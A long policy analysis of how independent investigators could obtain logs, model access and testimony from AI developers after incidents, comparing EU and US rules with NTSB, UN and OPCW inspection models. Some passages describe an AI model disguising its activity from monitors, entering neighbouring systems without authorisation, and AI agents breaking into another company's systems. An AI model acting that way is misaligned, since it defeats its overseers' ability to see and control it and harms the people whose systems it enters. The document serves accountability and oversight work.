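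Even with white-box access, Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The company called the results from its interpretation tools inconclusive by themselves, partly because the tools can produce made-up explanations. It also published two factual corrections, one of which reduced the number of neighbouring systems that the research model had entered from several to one. An outside investigator with the same material would probably have made mistakes too, but would have had less reason to prefer the July explanation.

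### A minimum evidence list

An investigator should not need a model's weights to look into every near miss. Ezell and colleagues suggest reserving the deepest access for severe incidents. Three tiers of access, each including everything in the one before, could put this into practice.

| Tier | When it applies | Minimum evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system nearly caused grave harm | Exact model version and settings; system prompt; prompts, outputs and tool calls, with personal details removed; recent changes; earlier reports of the same fault | Black-box tests of the same version, plus selected records |
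| 2 | A death or serious injury, or unauthorised entry to outside systems | Complete logs and written reasoning; safety-test results; monitoring alerts; internal messages about the fault; the deployer's own records | Grey-box, with at least several hundred reruns |
| 3 | Many deaths, or signs that a model deceived its developer or escaped its control | Transcripts from other uses of the model; training data and records; earlier versions; the weights | White-box, on the company's machines, with comparison experiments that the investigator designs |

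The patient's death belongs in the second tier, but the model's disguised activity belongs in the third even if it hurt nobody, because written reasoning and ordinary tests are least reliable when a model may be hiding something. The investigator should have third-tier access for both cases because they involve the same model.

Developers would object that the third tier exposes trade secrets and private conversations. That is a good reason to limit who can read the material, but a weaker reason to delete it, because the contents of a sealed copy stay private until someone opens it.

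Nobody can be sure on the first day how serious an incident will turn out to be, so the company should preserve the third-tier evidence after every incident, even if the investigator may at first read only the first tier. In the hospital case, the disguised activity came to light only a month after the patient died.

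## How an investigator could obtain a developer's evidence

In December 2026, an independent investigator could ask a developer for all of this evidence, but would have no legal right to any of it unless appointed by the European Commission to evaluate the model. European and American laws require developers to disclose information about incidents, but mostly to officials. Some developers have agreed to give outside evaluators access, and employees sometimes share what they know. An investigator without legal powers would have to build a case from several of these sources.

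### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest access rules now in force, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them. They apply to general-purpose models, such as the one the hospital's patient-ranking system is built on. The Commission can request documents and information from a model's provider. If these do not show whether the company is obeying the law, or if the Commission is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, it can demand access to the model, including source code. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

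The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so an outside investigator could in principle gain access to a model this way. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a "qualified alert" setting out the facts if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. The Commission decides whether to act.

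A model that hides its activity from monitoring software would be a strong candidate for an alert, because the same model probably serves customers all over Europe. A single death in one hospital would be a weaker candidate, and the panel might want to see similar cases from elsewhere first. An investigator with no official post could look for those cases and send them to the panel, which is probably the best way for them to use the European rules. However, the Act's confidentiality rules limit what officials and their experts may disclose, so the dead woman's family might learn very little from an evaluation.

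The AI Act also makes companies report serious incidents, but the duty that best fits the hospital death does not apply yet. That duty covers high-risk systems, and the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. Companies must report within 15 days in most cases, within ten days if someone died, and within two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. If the hospital's system counted as a medical device, the existing rules on devices might require a report anyway.

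A company may not investigate an incident in a way that alters the system and could affect a later examination of the causes until it has told the authorities about the incident. This rule protects the evidence for a few days, but an investigator would need it protected for months.

Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines and asks for a root-cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the EU had not yet described how to do this analysis or what information to use. If a company chooses its own method and evidence, officials may receive a confident explanation that they cannot check.

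### Short reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it could fit on a single page and need not include any logs.

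Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, so an investigator could bring a suspected case to the state's attention. But the investigator would have no right to see the developer's own report.

SB 53 may help an investigator more through the documents it makes large developers publish, including a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer can remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could compare the company's published promises with what it did, and would know that there was a complete copy a court or regulator could later seek. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of an emerging consensus that frontier AI regulation should have developers adopt and publish such frameworks, so investigators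 should have more of them to use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Neither law would let an investigator, or the officials who receive the reports, switch off a dangerous system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how laws halt dangerous machines, finds that American state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not create powers to interrupt a running system.

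The fines are also small for a large company. Suppose a developer has revenue of $30 billion a year:

| Law | Maximum fine | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 18 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 53 minutes |
| EU AI Act, for refusing the Commission access | 3 per cent of turnover, here $900 million | 11 days |

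Lawsuits might worry the company more than fines. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that compulsory reporting could lead to litigation and that sweeping requirements might produce little useful information. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database of AI incidents, argued that reporting reduces the risk, because a company that reported incidents and made improvements would have proof that it had acted reasonably. Who is right probably depends on the company. A report helps a developer that fixed the fault promptly, but it hurts one that ignored the fault and so gives that developer more reason to be vague.

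### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before the US Congress would give outsiders much deeper access than the state laws do, but none has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

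| Bill | Who would examine models | Main pressure on the developer | How an independent expert could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | By working for a verification organisation |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | By working for a verification organisation |
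| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability when a model takes unintended actions against third parties | By joining the evaluators or sending them evidence |

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have required developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could have chosen to receive the reports too. The penalty was up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so a developer that failed to comply for 100 days could have owed $100 million. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the July bill set a 72-hour deadline, and three of its four kinds of reportable incident did not require actual harm. The model's disguised activity would therefore have been easier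 to include under the bill. The revised bill may differ on these points.

It matters whether the government or a private organisation examines the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach. But government evaluators would be poorly placed to investigate an incident like the strike on the school in Minab, where the government's own conduct is in question. A private verifier might do better there, provided it did not depend on government contracts.

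The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators would probably not arrive until July 2028. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill would let states adopt stronger protections. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

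A narrower proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most serious cases, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. An investigator might benefit indirectly if a committee held a public hearing.

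Officials can have a lot of power over a developer and still tell the public little. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, and the company had to withdraw them from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality. Perez notes that the government has not published the order or disclosed a specific national security finding, though it did point to a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified the order. Outsiders could not judge who was right, so any law that gives officials access should also specify what they must publish.

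### Evidence from the family's own claim

The dead woman's family may be able to get documents that the investigator can't, because the family can sue. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, so it might not apply to the version of the system that misread the patient's oxygen level.

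The family could offer to hire the investigator as its expert witness, which would give the investigator access to the disclosed documents. The investigator should refuse, because accepting would let the developer fairly say that the public report came from the other side in a lawsuit. It would be better for the family to share whatever the court allows, and for the investigator to ask the developer to comment on it.

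### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that outside evaluators be embedded in AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, according to Perez. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

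Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start before they know what standards to audit against.

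| | What they can see | What the company can hold back | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Narrow redactions | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Confidential information, and it can request a delay | Yes, subject to those limits |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Still to be settled | Still to be settled | Still to be settled |

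Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

An embedded assessor can start much sooner than a visiting rapporteur because they are already at the company. The torture rapporteur waited an average of 14 months for a visit, while an assessor with the right permissions could look for a log the same day as the incident. Assessors also learn the company's systems, so they are more likely to notice if a log is missing.

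But these arrangements have much the same consent problem as country visits. The company decides whom to admit, if anyone, and agrees the scope. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and that Congress should make independent audits compulsory. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also called for legislation to require independent monitors at every company. He introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate less than three months later.

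Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but American bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't make them leave. Even so, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. An AI evaluator who needs the company's permission to stay has an additional reason to defer to it.

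In some ways the developers keep more control than a government has over a rapporteur's visit, because a government cannot delete the rapporteur's findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information. Anthropic had the right to make only narrow redactions, but that was enough to remove most of what METR had found most informative in its October report.

Delays can also be dangerous. In the earlier example, 41 hospitals saw 20,000 patients a year with low oxygen. If a developer asked for 30 days to review a report on the fault, about 1,600 more of these patients would pass through the system before the hospitals learned of it:

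20,000 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1,640

An agreement with assessors should therefore let them warn affected customers immediately, even if the full report has to wait.

An outside investigator could ask assessors for help, but their agreements with developers might forbid them to discuss what they had seen. Developers could address this by adding an incident clause, which would require assessors to secure the relevant records on the day the investigator notified the company of a serious incident, and to confirm publicly that they had done so. The assessors would not have to show the records to anyone yet. A company that was confident in its safety record would give up very little by agreeing, and the victim's family would know that the evidence still existed.

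### What employees know and what they risk

Employees can tell an investigator about events that logs don't record. Logs can show that a model misread a number, for example, but not that an engineer warned about the problem in a meeting and was overruled. Employees also know which records exist. An investigator can't ask for a test result without knowing that somebody ran the test, and a former employee who mentions it might save weeks of guessing.

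Most laws that protect whistleblowers were not written for disclosures to an independent investigator. California's SB 53 protects employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

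SB 53 probably would not protect someone in the sales department who knew that the system had misread oxygen levels before, because the law doesn't cover that job and one death is far below its threshold for catastrophic risk. Nor would it protect an engineer who does qualify but goes only to an outside investigator, who is not on the law's list of recipients. Other employment laws might help, but the investigator should explain the risk at the start and urge every witness to see a lawyer before handing over documents.

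European law gives whistleblowers more protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public, and an employer that punishes them has to prove it had another reason. In the United States, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the provisions the federal draft took from earlier bipartisan bills, but that draft is not law.

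UN experts have long had to deal with retaliation against people who help them. The Secretary-General publishes an annual report on reprisals against those who cooperate with the UN. It describes cases by country, with governments' replies and updates on earlier cases, and leaves out names where publishing them could put someone in more danger. Special rapporteurs also write to governments about reprisals. These reports and letters cannot reinstate someone who was dismissed or free someone who was imprisoned, but they make retaliation harder to hide.

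An AI investigator could keep a similar public record of dismissals, lawsuits and cancelled shares, with the company's explanation next to each complaint. The explanation would be essential, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

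OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

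These statements do not settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a genuine rule while trying to give METR what they thought it needed. An investigator would want to see the policy, the messages to METR and how OpenAI treated other employees who had broken the same policy. For example, the researchers' account would look stronger if OpenAI had only warned engineers who shared similar material with a supplier, while OpenAI's account would look stronger if it had fired those engineers too.

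The dismissals could deter witnesses even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because an employee who is unsure what counts as sensitive will probably say nothing. A month later, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, which at least gives staff an approved outside group to talk to. Such agreements should state in writing what employees may discuss with the assessors, and should protect anyone who makes an honest mistake about the limits.

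### Secrets and how to protect them

Developers that refuse to hand over evidence will usually say that it is confidential, and they will often be right. But the reasons for keeping evidence from the public do not always justify withholding it from an investigator.

| What needs protection | Why | Remedy | What the remedy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A competitor could copy the training method | A secure reading room at the company, and experts who promise not to work for competitors for two years | Other scientists can't repeat the analysis |
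| Users' privacy | Logs may contain medical details or private conversations | Software removes names first, and the investigator reads only the relevant sessions | The software may remove a detail that matters |
| Security-sensitive details | Criminals could reuse an attack | The report describes the weakness, and the technical steps wait until there is a fix | Readers have to trust the description for a while |
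| Legal advice | People need to speak frankly to their lawyers | The investigator asks for the underlying facts and a list of withheld documents | Some of the company's own analysis stays hidden |
| State secrets | Publication could expose military methods or intelligence sources | An expert with a security clearance reads the records and writes an unclassified summary | The state decides who gets the clearance |

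The reading room is the most widely useful of these remedies. The investigator's engineer would leave with only notes. The company could search the notes for long passages of code or data, but if they also name witnesses, an outsider such as a retired judge should do this instead.

The same judge could settle disputes about redaction. If the company appealed against one of the investigator's decisions, the judge would read the disputed passage and rule within five days. Suppose the draft report says that the model misread an oxygen level of 82 per cent in one run out of fifty, and that the developer bought training data from a particular supplier. The developer calls both facts trade secrets. The judge might remove the supplier's name, which patients don't need, but should leave in the error rate, because publishing it would embarrass the company without helping a competitor build anything.

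Legal privilege is harder to get around. Lawyers often direct a company's inquiry into a serious incident, so the company may be able to withhold the resulting memos as confidential legal advice. In the United States, this privilege protects what an engineer tells the lawyers about the oxygen error, but not the log of the error. Courts sometimes reject overly broad claims. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit.

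An investigator without legal powers can't ask a judge to do this. A developer could also have an honest reason to refuse to show the investigator a privileged memo, because sharing it voluntarily might forfeit the right to withhold it from the family's lawyers. The investigator should instead interview the engineers about what they saw, and ask for the date, author and general subject of every document the developer is withholding. If the list showed that the developer's lawyers had received a memo about oxygen readings two months before the death, the family would know which document to ask a court for.

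State secrets are the hardest to investigate, because the state may be both the subject of the inquiry and the only body that can grant a clearance. In the Minab case, an American with the right clearance might read the analysts' prompts and the model's answers, but could not describe them to colleagues without permission, and the government could withdraw the clearance. The unclassified summary should therefore list the questions the expert could not answer and disclose whether the government changed the text.

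The table applies only to records that still exist, and none of these remedies can recover a record that the company has deleted. Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments on AI governance and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a shutdown, what evidence to preserve and when the system may run again. The preservation letter would therefore have to come before any argument about confidentiality.

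| Route | Logs and prompts | Test results and monitoring alerts | Internal messages | The model itself | Can an independent expert use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious-incident report | A summary at most | A summary at most | No | No | No right to read it |
| European Commission request or evaluation | If the Commission asks | If the Commission asks | If the Commission asks | Yes | Only by appointment |
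| California and New York incident reports | No | A summary at most | No | No | Can tip off California, but not read the developer's report |
| Pending federal bills | Probably | Yes | Depends on the final text | Yes | Not yet law |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Only with METR's and Anthropic's agreement |
| OpenAI's assessors | Within the agreed scope | Within the agreed scope | Within the agreed scope | Within the agreed scope | Only with OpenAI's agreement |
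| Auditors under the White House accord | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Current and former employees | Descriptions, and sometimes copies | Descriptions, and sometimes copies | Descriptions, and sometimes copies | No | Yes, but the witness may have no protection |
| The family's lawsuit | If the court orders it | If the court orders it | If the court orders it, except legal advice | Possibly | With the family's and the court's permission |
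| The hospital | Its own copies | Whatever the developer shared | Its own correspondence | Tests of its own installation | Yes, if the hospital agrees and its contract allows it |

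## Investigators with legal powers, and proposals to copy them for AI

Some investigators have the legal power to obtain evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter a crash site and demand an airline's records. Governments have agreed by treaty to let the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture enter prisons and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enter chemical plants. All three bodies accepted limits in exchange for these powers, and an AI investigator with similar powers would probably have to accept some of the same limits.

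| | NTSB | Torture subcommittee | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every civil aircraft accident, and some others | A programme of visits, with no incident needed | Routine checks, a member state's accusation, or an alleged attack |
| Entry | A legal right within the United States | Any place of detention in a member state | Declared sites, or any site after an accusation |
| Evidence | Wreckage, records and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Records and private interviews | Samples, records and interviews, within limits the host can negotiate |
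| Independence | Five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms | 25 experts whom member states elect | International staff who answer to member states |
| Publication | Full report, free online | Confidential unless the state agrees, with one exception | Inspection reports go to states; reports naming attackers are public |
| Follow-up | The transport department must answer within 90 days | Talks, return visits and a fund for reforms | Member states vote on any penalty |

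### The US transport safety board

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and separated the two in 1974, because the board might have to criticise the department. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the board to investigate every civil aircraft accident and allows it to investigate other transport accidents that are catastrophic or recurring. It doesn't need a complaint to begin, and companies don't decide which events count. Investigators can enter the site, examine the wreckage and read company records, and federal courts enforce the board's subpoenas. Its inquiry has priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general finds that the accident may have been an intentional crime, in which case the FBI takes the lead.

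The board has too few people to do all of this alone. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) puts the board's workload at more than 1,300 new accidents a year, and its *FY2027 Budget Submission* reports 416 employees as of September 2025. The board therefore uses a "party system". The manufacturer, the airline and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lend specialists to the inquiry and must hand over whatever they find. They can't send lawyers or insurers and have no say in the board's decision on the probable cause.

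This gives the board engineers who know the aircraft, but they work for companies that may face lawsuits over the crash. A 2000 study by the research organisation RAND found that the party system worked well enough in most cases, but that this conflict of interest might jeopardise an investigation's integrity, or appear to. Featherston and Sterman report this finding in *Fly By* and also criticise the board for sending nobody to the scene of at least 21.8 per cent of fatal crashes in an average year between 2015 and 2023. The board often left the work at the scene to the FAA, whose own rules or inspections might have contributed to a crash.

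One of those crashes killed the lawyer Steve Barnes and his niece in October 2020. NTSB staff first examined the wreckage about six weeks later, and the board concluded that Barnes had lost control for "undetermined reasons". A senior NTSB adviser said the board had lost no information by staying away. Barnes's partner thinks investigators might have found something at the scene, though neither can now prove their view.

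Legal powers also can't recover a record that no longer exists. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off. NTSB investigators reached the aircraft within 22 hours, but its cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and had already recorded over the emergency. Congress has since ordered airliners to carry recorders that keep 25 hours. An AI board would have the same problem with deleted logs unless lawmakers set a minimum storage time before its first investigation.

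The board can discipline a party, as it did in the same inquiry when Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation without permission. The board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information, but Boeing remained a party and still had to answer the board's questions.

Companies accept all this partly because the board can't fine them or ground their aircraft, and because nobody suing for damages can use its report as evidence. An engineer can therefore admit a design mistake with less fear that the board's conclusion will decide a lawsuit. Families who sue can still use the facts its investigators collect, but not the board's opinion about the cause. Airlines also need passengers to believe that somebody competent investigates every crash. AI developers may feel less of this pressure, since few patients would know which model a hospital uses, let alone refuse treatment because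 of it.

The board's independence has limits too. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown sued.

By September 2024 the NTSB had issued 15,555 safety recommendations. It can't enforce them, but the Department of Transportation must say within 90 days whether it will carry out each one it receives, and explain any refusal. The board has long said that recipients accept roughly 80 per cent of its recommendations. This figure isn't directly comparable with the water rapporteur's 7 per cent with good progress, because the NTSB decides for itself what counts as acceptable action, recipients have often had many years to act, and the changes differ in difficulty, since fitting a warning light is easier than reforming a water ministry.

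Even so, the board's most important recommendations can stall. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board issued urgent recommendations that the transport secretary acted on immediately, according to the NTSB. Its final report made 50 recommendations, including one that would require more aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. In a simulation, this equipment first warned the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision.

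The NTSB had no power to require the equipment. In February 2026 it told House leaders that their bill fell short of its recommendations (NTSB, 2026). They took its advice and revised the text in March, as a later NTSB statement acknowledges. But *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in late July the board was still pressing Congress to reconcile competing House and Senate measures.

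### Consent in advance for prison visits

The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture began work in 2007 under a treaty that more than 90 states have joined. States that join agree in advance to admit the subcommittee to any place where they detain people, whereas a rapporteur needs consent for each visit. A state can object to a visit to a particular place only temporarily and for urgent reasons, such as serious disorder there. The subcommittee's members choose whom to interview and hold the interviews in private.

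The subcommittee draws up a programme of visits and can make them before anything has gone wrong. It chose the first countries by lot, so a visit did not imply an accusation. An AI inspector who worked this way could check whether a developer was keeping its logs, without waiting until someone needed them. But the subcommittee does not investigate individual cases, and an inspector with the same mandate could not tell the dead woman's family what had happened to her.

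States accepted this access largely because the subcommittee keeps its reports confidential until the state agrees to publish them. But if a state refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the UN's Committee against Torture can publish the report or make a public statement. States also have a financial reason to be open, because a UN fund helps pay for reforms only where the state has published the subcommittee's recommendations.

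Confidentiality would be a poor choice after a death. The developer might fix the fault quietly, but other hospitals would not know they had been using a dangerous system, and the family would have to trust an inspector who couldn't tell them anything. Confidentiality would make more sense for routine visits, with a rule that the inspector must warn customers about any immediate danger.

A treaty also binds only the countries that join it, and neither the United States nor China has joined this one. Even a member government may fail to give inspectors full access. The subcommittee suspended its visit to Australia, a member, in October 2022 because New South Wales had refused it entry and Queensland had restricted its access to some sites. It cancelled the rest of the visit the following February. A government that signed an AI treaty would similarly need a national law requiring private companies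 to admit inspectors.

### Chemical inspections and the naming of attackers

The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. Its inspectors routinely visit declared chemical sites, including ordinary factories whose products could be used in weapons. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, if 31 of its 41 member states vote against it within 12 hours of the request.

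On paper this is the strongest power of entry any of the three bodies has, but no state used it in the convention's first 28 years. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its information, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect an accusation in return. Defenders of the system argue that the threat of an inspection deters cheating even if none takes place, which may be true but is very hard to test.

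Governments and companies accepted the inspections for several reasons:

- Every member takes the same risk, so a state that opens its own factories gains the right to look at its rivals'.
- The host can protect secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment, logging off computers or letting inspectors into only a random selection of rooms.
- Members restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so American chemical companies, which wanted to keep exporting, lobbied for the United States to join.

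Managed access would suit a developer's offices fairly well, but the inspection timetable would not. The host can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Inspectors watch the exits while they wait, because a chemical reactor is hard to remove unseen. But in that time someone could delete a log or copy a model's weights to another country, and inspectors at the exits would not see it. An AI treaty would need to require developers to freeze their records as soon as a state requested an inspection.

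An OPCW team with less power has achieved more. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW inquiry that had been identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The next year OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation's own staff that job. Syria refused to cooperate with the new team, which worked from interviews, samples, munition remnants and satellite images. In 2023 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in the town of Douma.

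UN rapporteurs use much the same standard and method, but the team had laboratories, a permanent staff and the backing of an organisation of states, the OPCW. After the team's first report, its members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation. That was a mild penalty for a chemical attack, but more than usually follows a rapporteur's report.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

In *The Imperative for a UN Special Rapporteur on AI and Human Rights* (2024), Marc Rotenberg proposed adding an AI expert to the UN's special procedures. Rotenberg founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of experts and advocates. He thought a rapporteur would complement the UN's existing AI principles and advisory bodies, and would bring "agility, authority, and competence". The claim about agility is the most convincing, because a rapporteur can write to a company within days while a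 treaty takes years. The claim about authority is more doubtful, because few companies reply. The post would also focus on human rights, so it would be much better suited to investigating the death in the invented hospital case than the model's disguised activity.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a body with even weaker powers. It would ask named organisations who controls their AI systems and judge whether the answers are sound. It could show when a company had gone ahead without an answer, but it could not stop anything. As a safeguard, the body would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years.

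Most American proposals use the NTSB as their model instead. In 2023 OODA Loop's *Is it Time for an "AI NTSB"?* called it surprising that lawmakers had paid the idea so little attention. It cited the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government launched in 2022, three decades after the first call for a "Cyber NTSB". The board's members were officials and company experts, who reviewed major cyber incidents. It had no subpoena power, but Microsoft cooperated with a review that blamed the company for an avoidable break-in by Chinese hackers. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An executive order had created the board, so it had much less protection than an agency with its own statute.

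The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 revived the idea. In September, *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency. Two months later, members of both parties in Congress proposed a single board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Whether such a board outlasts the previous one will depend on details such as fixed terms for its members and its own budget.

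*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research group GovAI, argues that voluntary inquiries are not enough. Californian officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation. A voluntary investigation followed and found useful lessons, but its limited scope left important questions open. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules requiring developers to keep certain data, and checks that developers have fixed the fault.

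It also calls for AI agents to be easier to trace. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents, according to Perez. The victim of an AI agent may not know whom to name in a complaint, whereas an accident board can identify a crashed aircraft by its registration number.

Another plan, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), would require a developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a model, explaining why the release is safe. Anything that later weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, even if no harm had occurred. If the developer in the hospital case had claimed that its monitors could see everything the model did, the disguised activity would have been reportable on the day it was discovered. However, a developer could protect itself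 by claiming as little as possible, so officials would need to reject vague cases.

National boards would still struggle with a system that operates in many countries. In May 2026 The Future Society published a report on cross-border incidents, co-authored by Caio Vieira Machado. It argues that the damage from general-purpose AI "does not respect borders" and that existing ways of sharing information and responding are inadequate (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, 2026). The report's six pillars are meant to help governments, international bodies and developers detect, prepare for and respond to incidents together. In October the organisation reduced this to two needs: governments must be able to respond quickly at home and to warn each other through dedicated channels.

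When the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of children, Indonesia banned it, the British regulator Ofcom demanded answers and California's attorney general invoked state law. Just Security points out that none of them could compel action elsewhere, although such images are illegal almost everywhere. This is good evidence of the problem, but a channel for warnings would not provide an investigator. Kenya would learn through it that a model had failed in Portugal, and somebody would still have to find out why.

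The UN's scientific panel on AI does not fill this gap either, because it can't demand a company's logs, but its members could use an investigator's reports. *Who Can Say No?* reports that the panel has noted that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. For example, ten national boards might each consider a misread oxygen level a local fault until somebody compared their findings.

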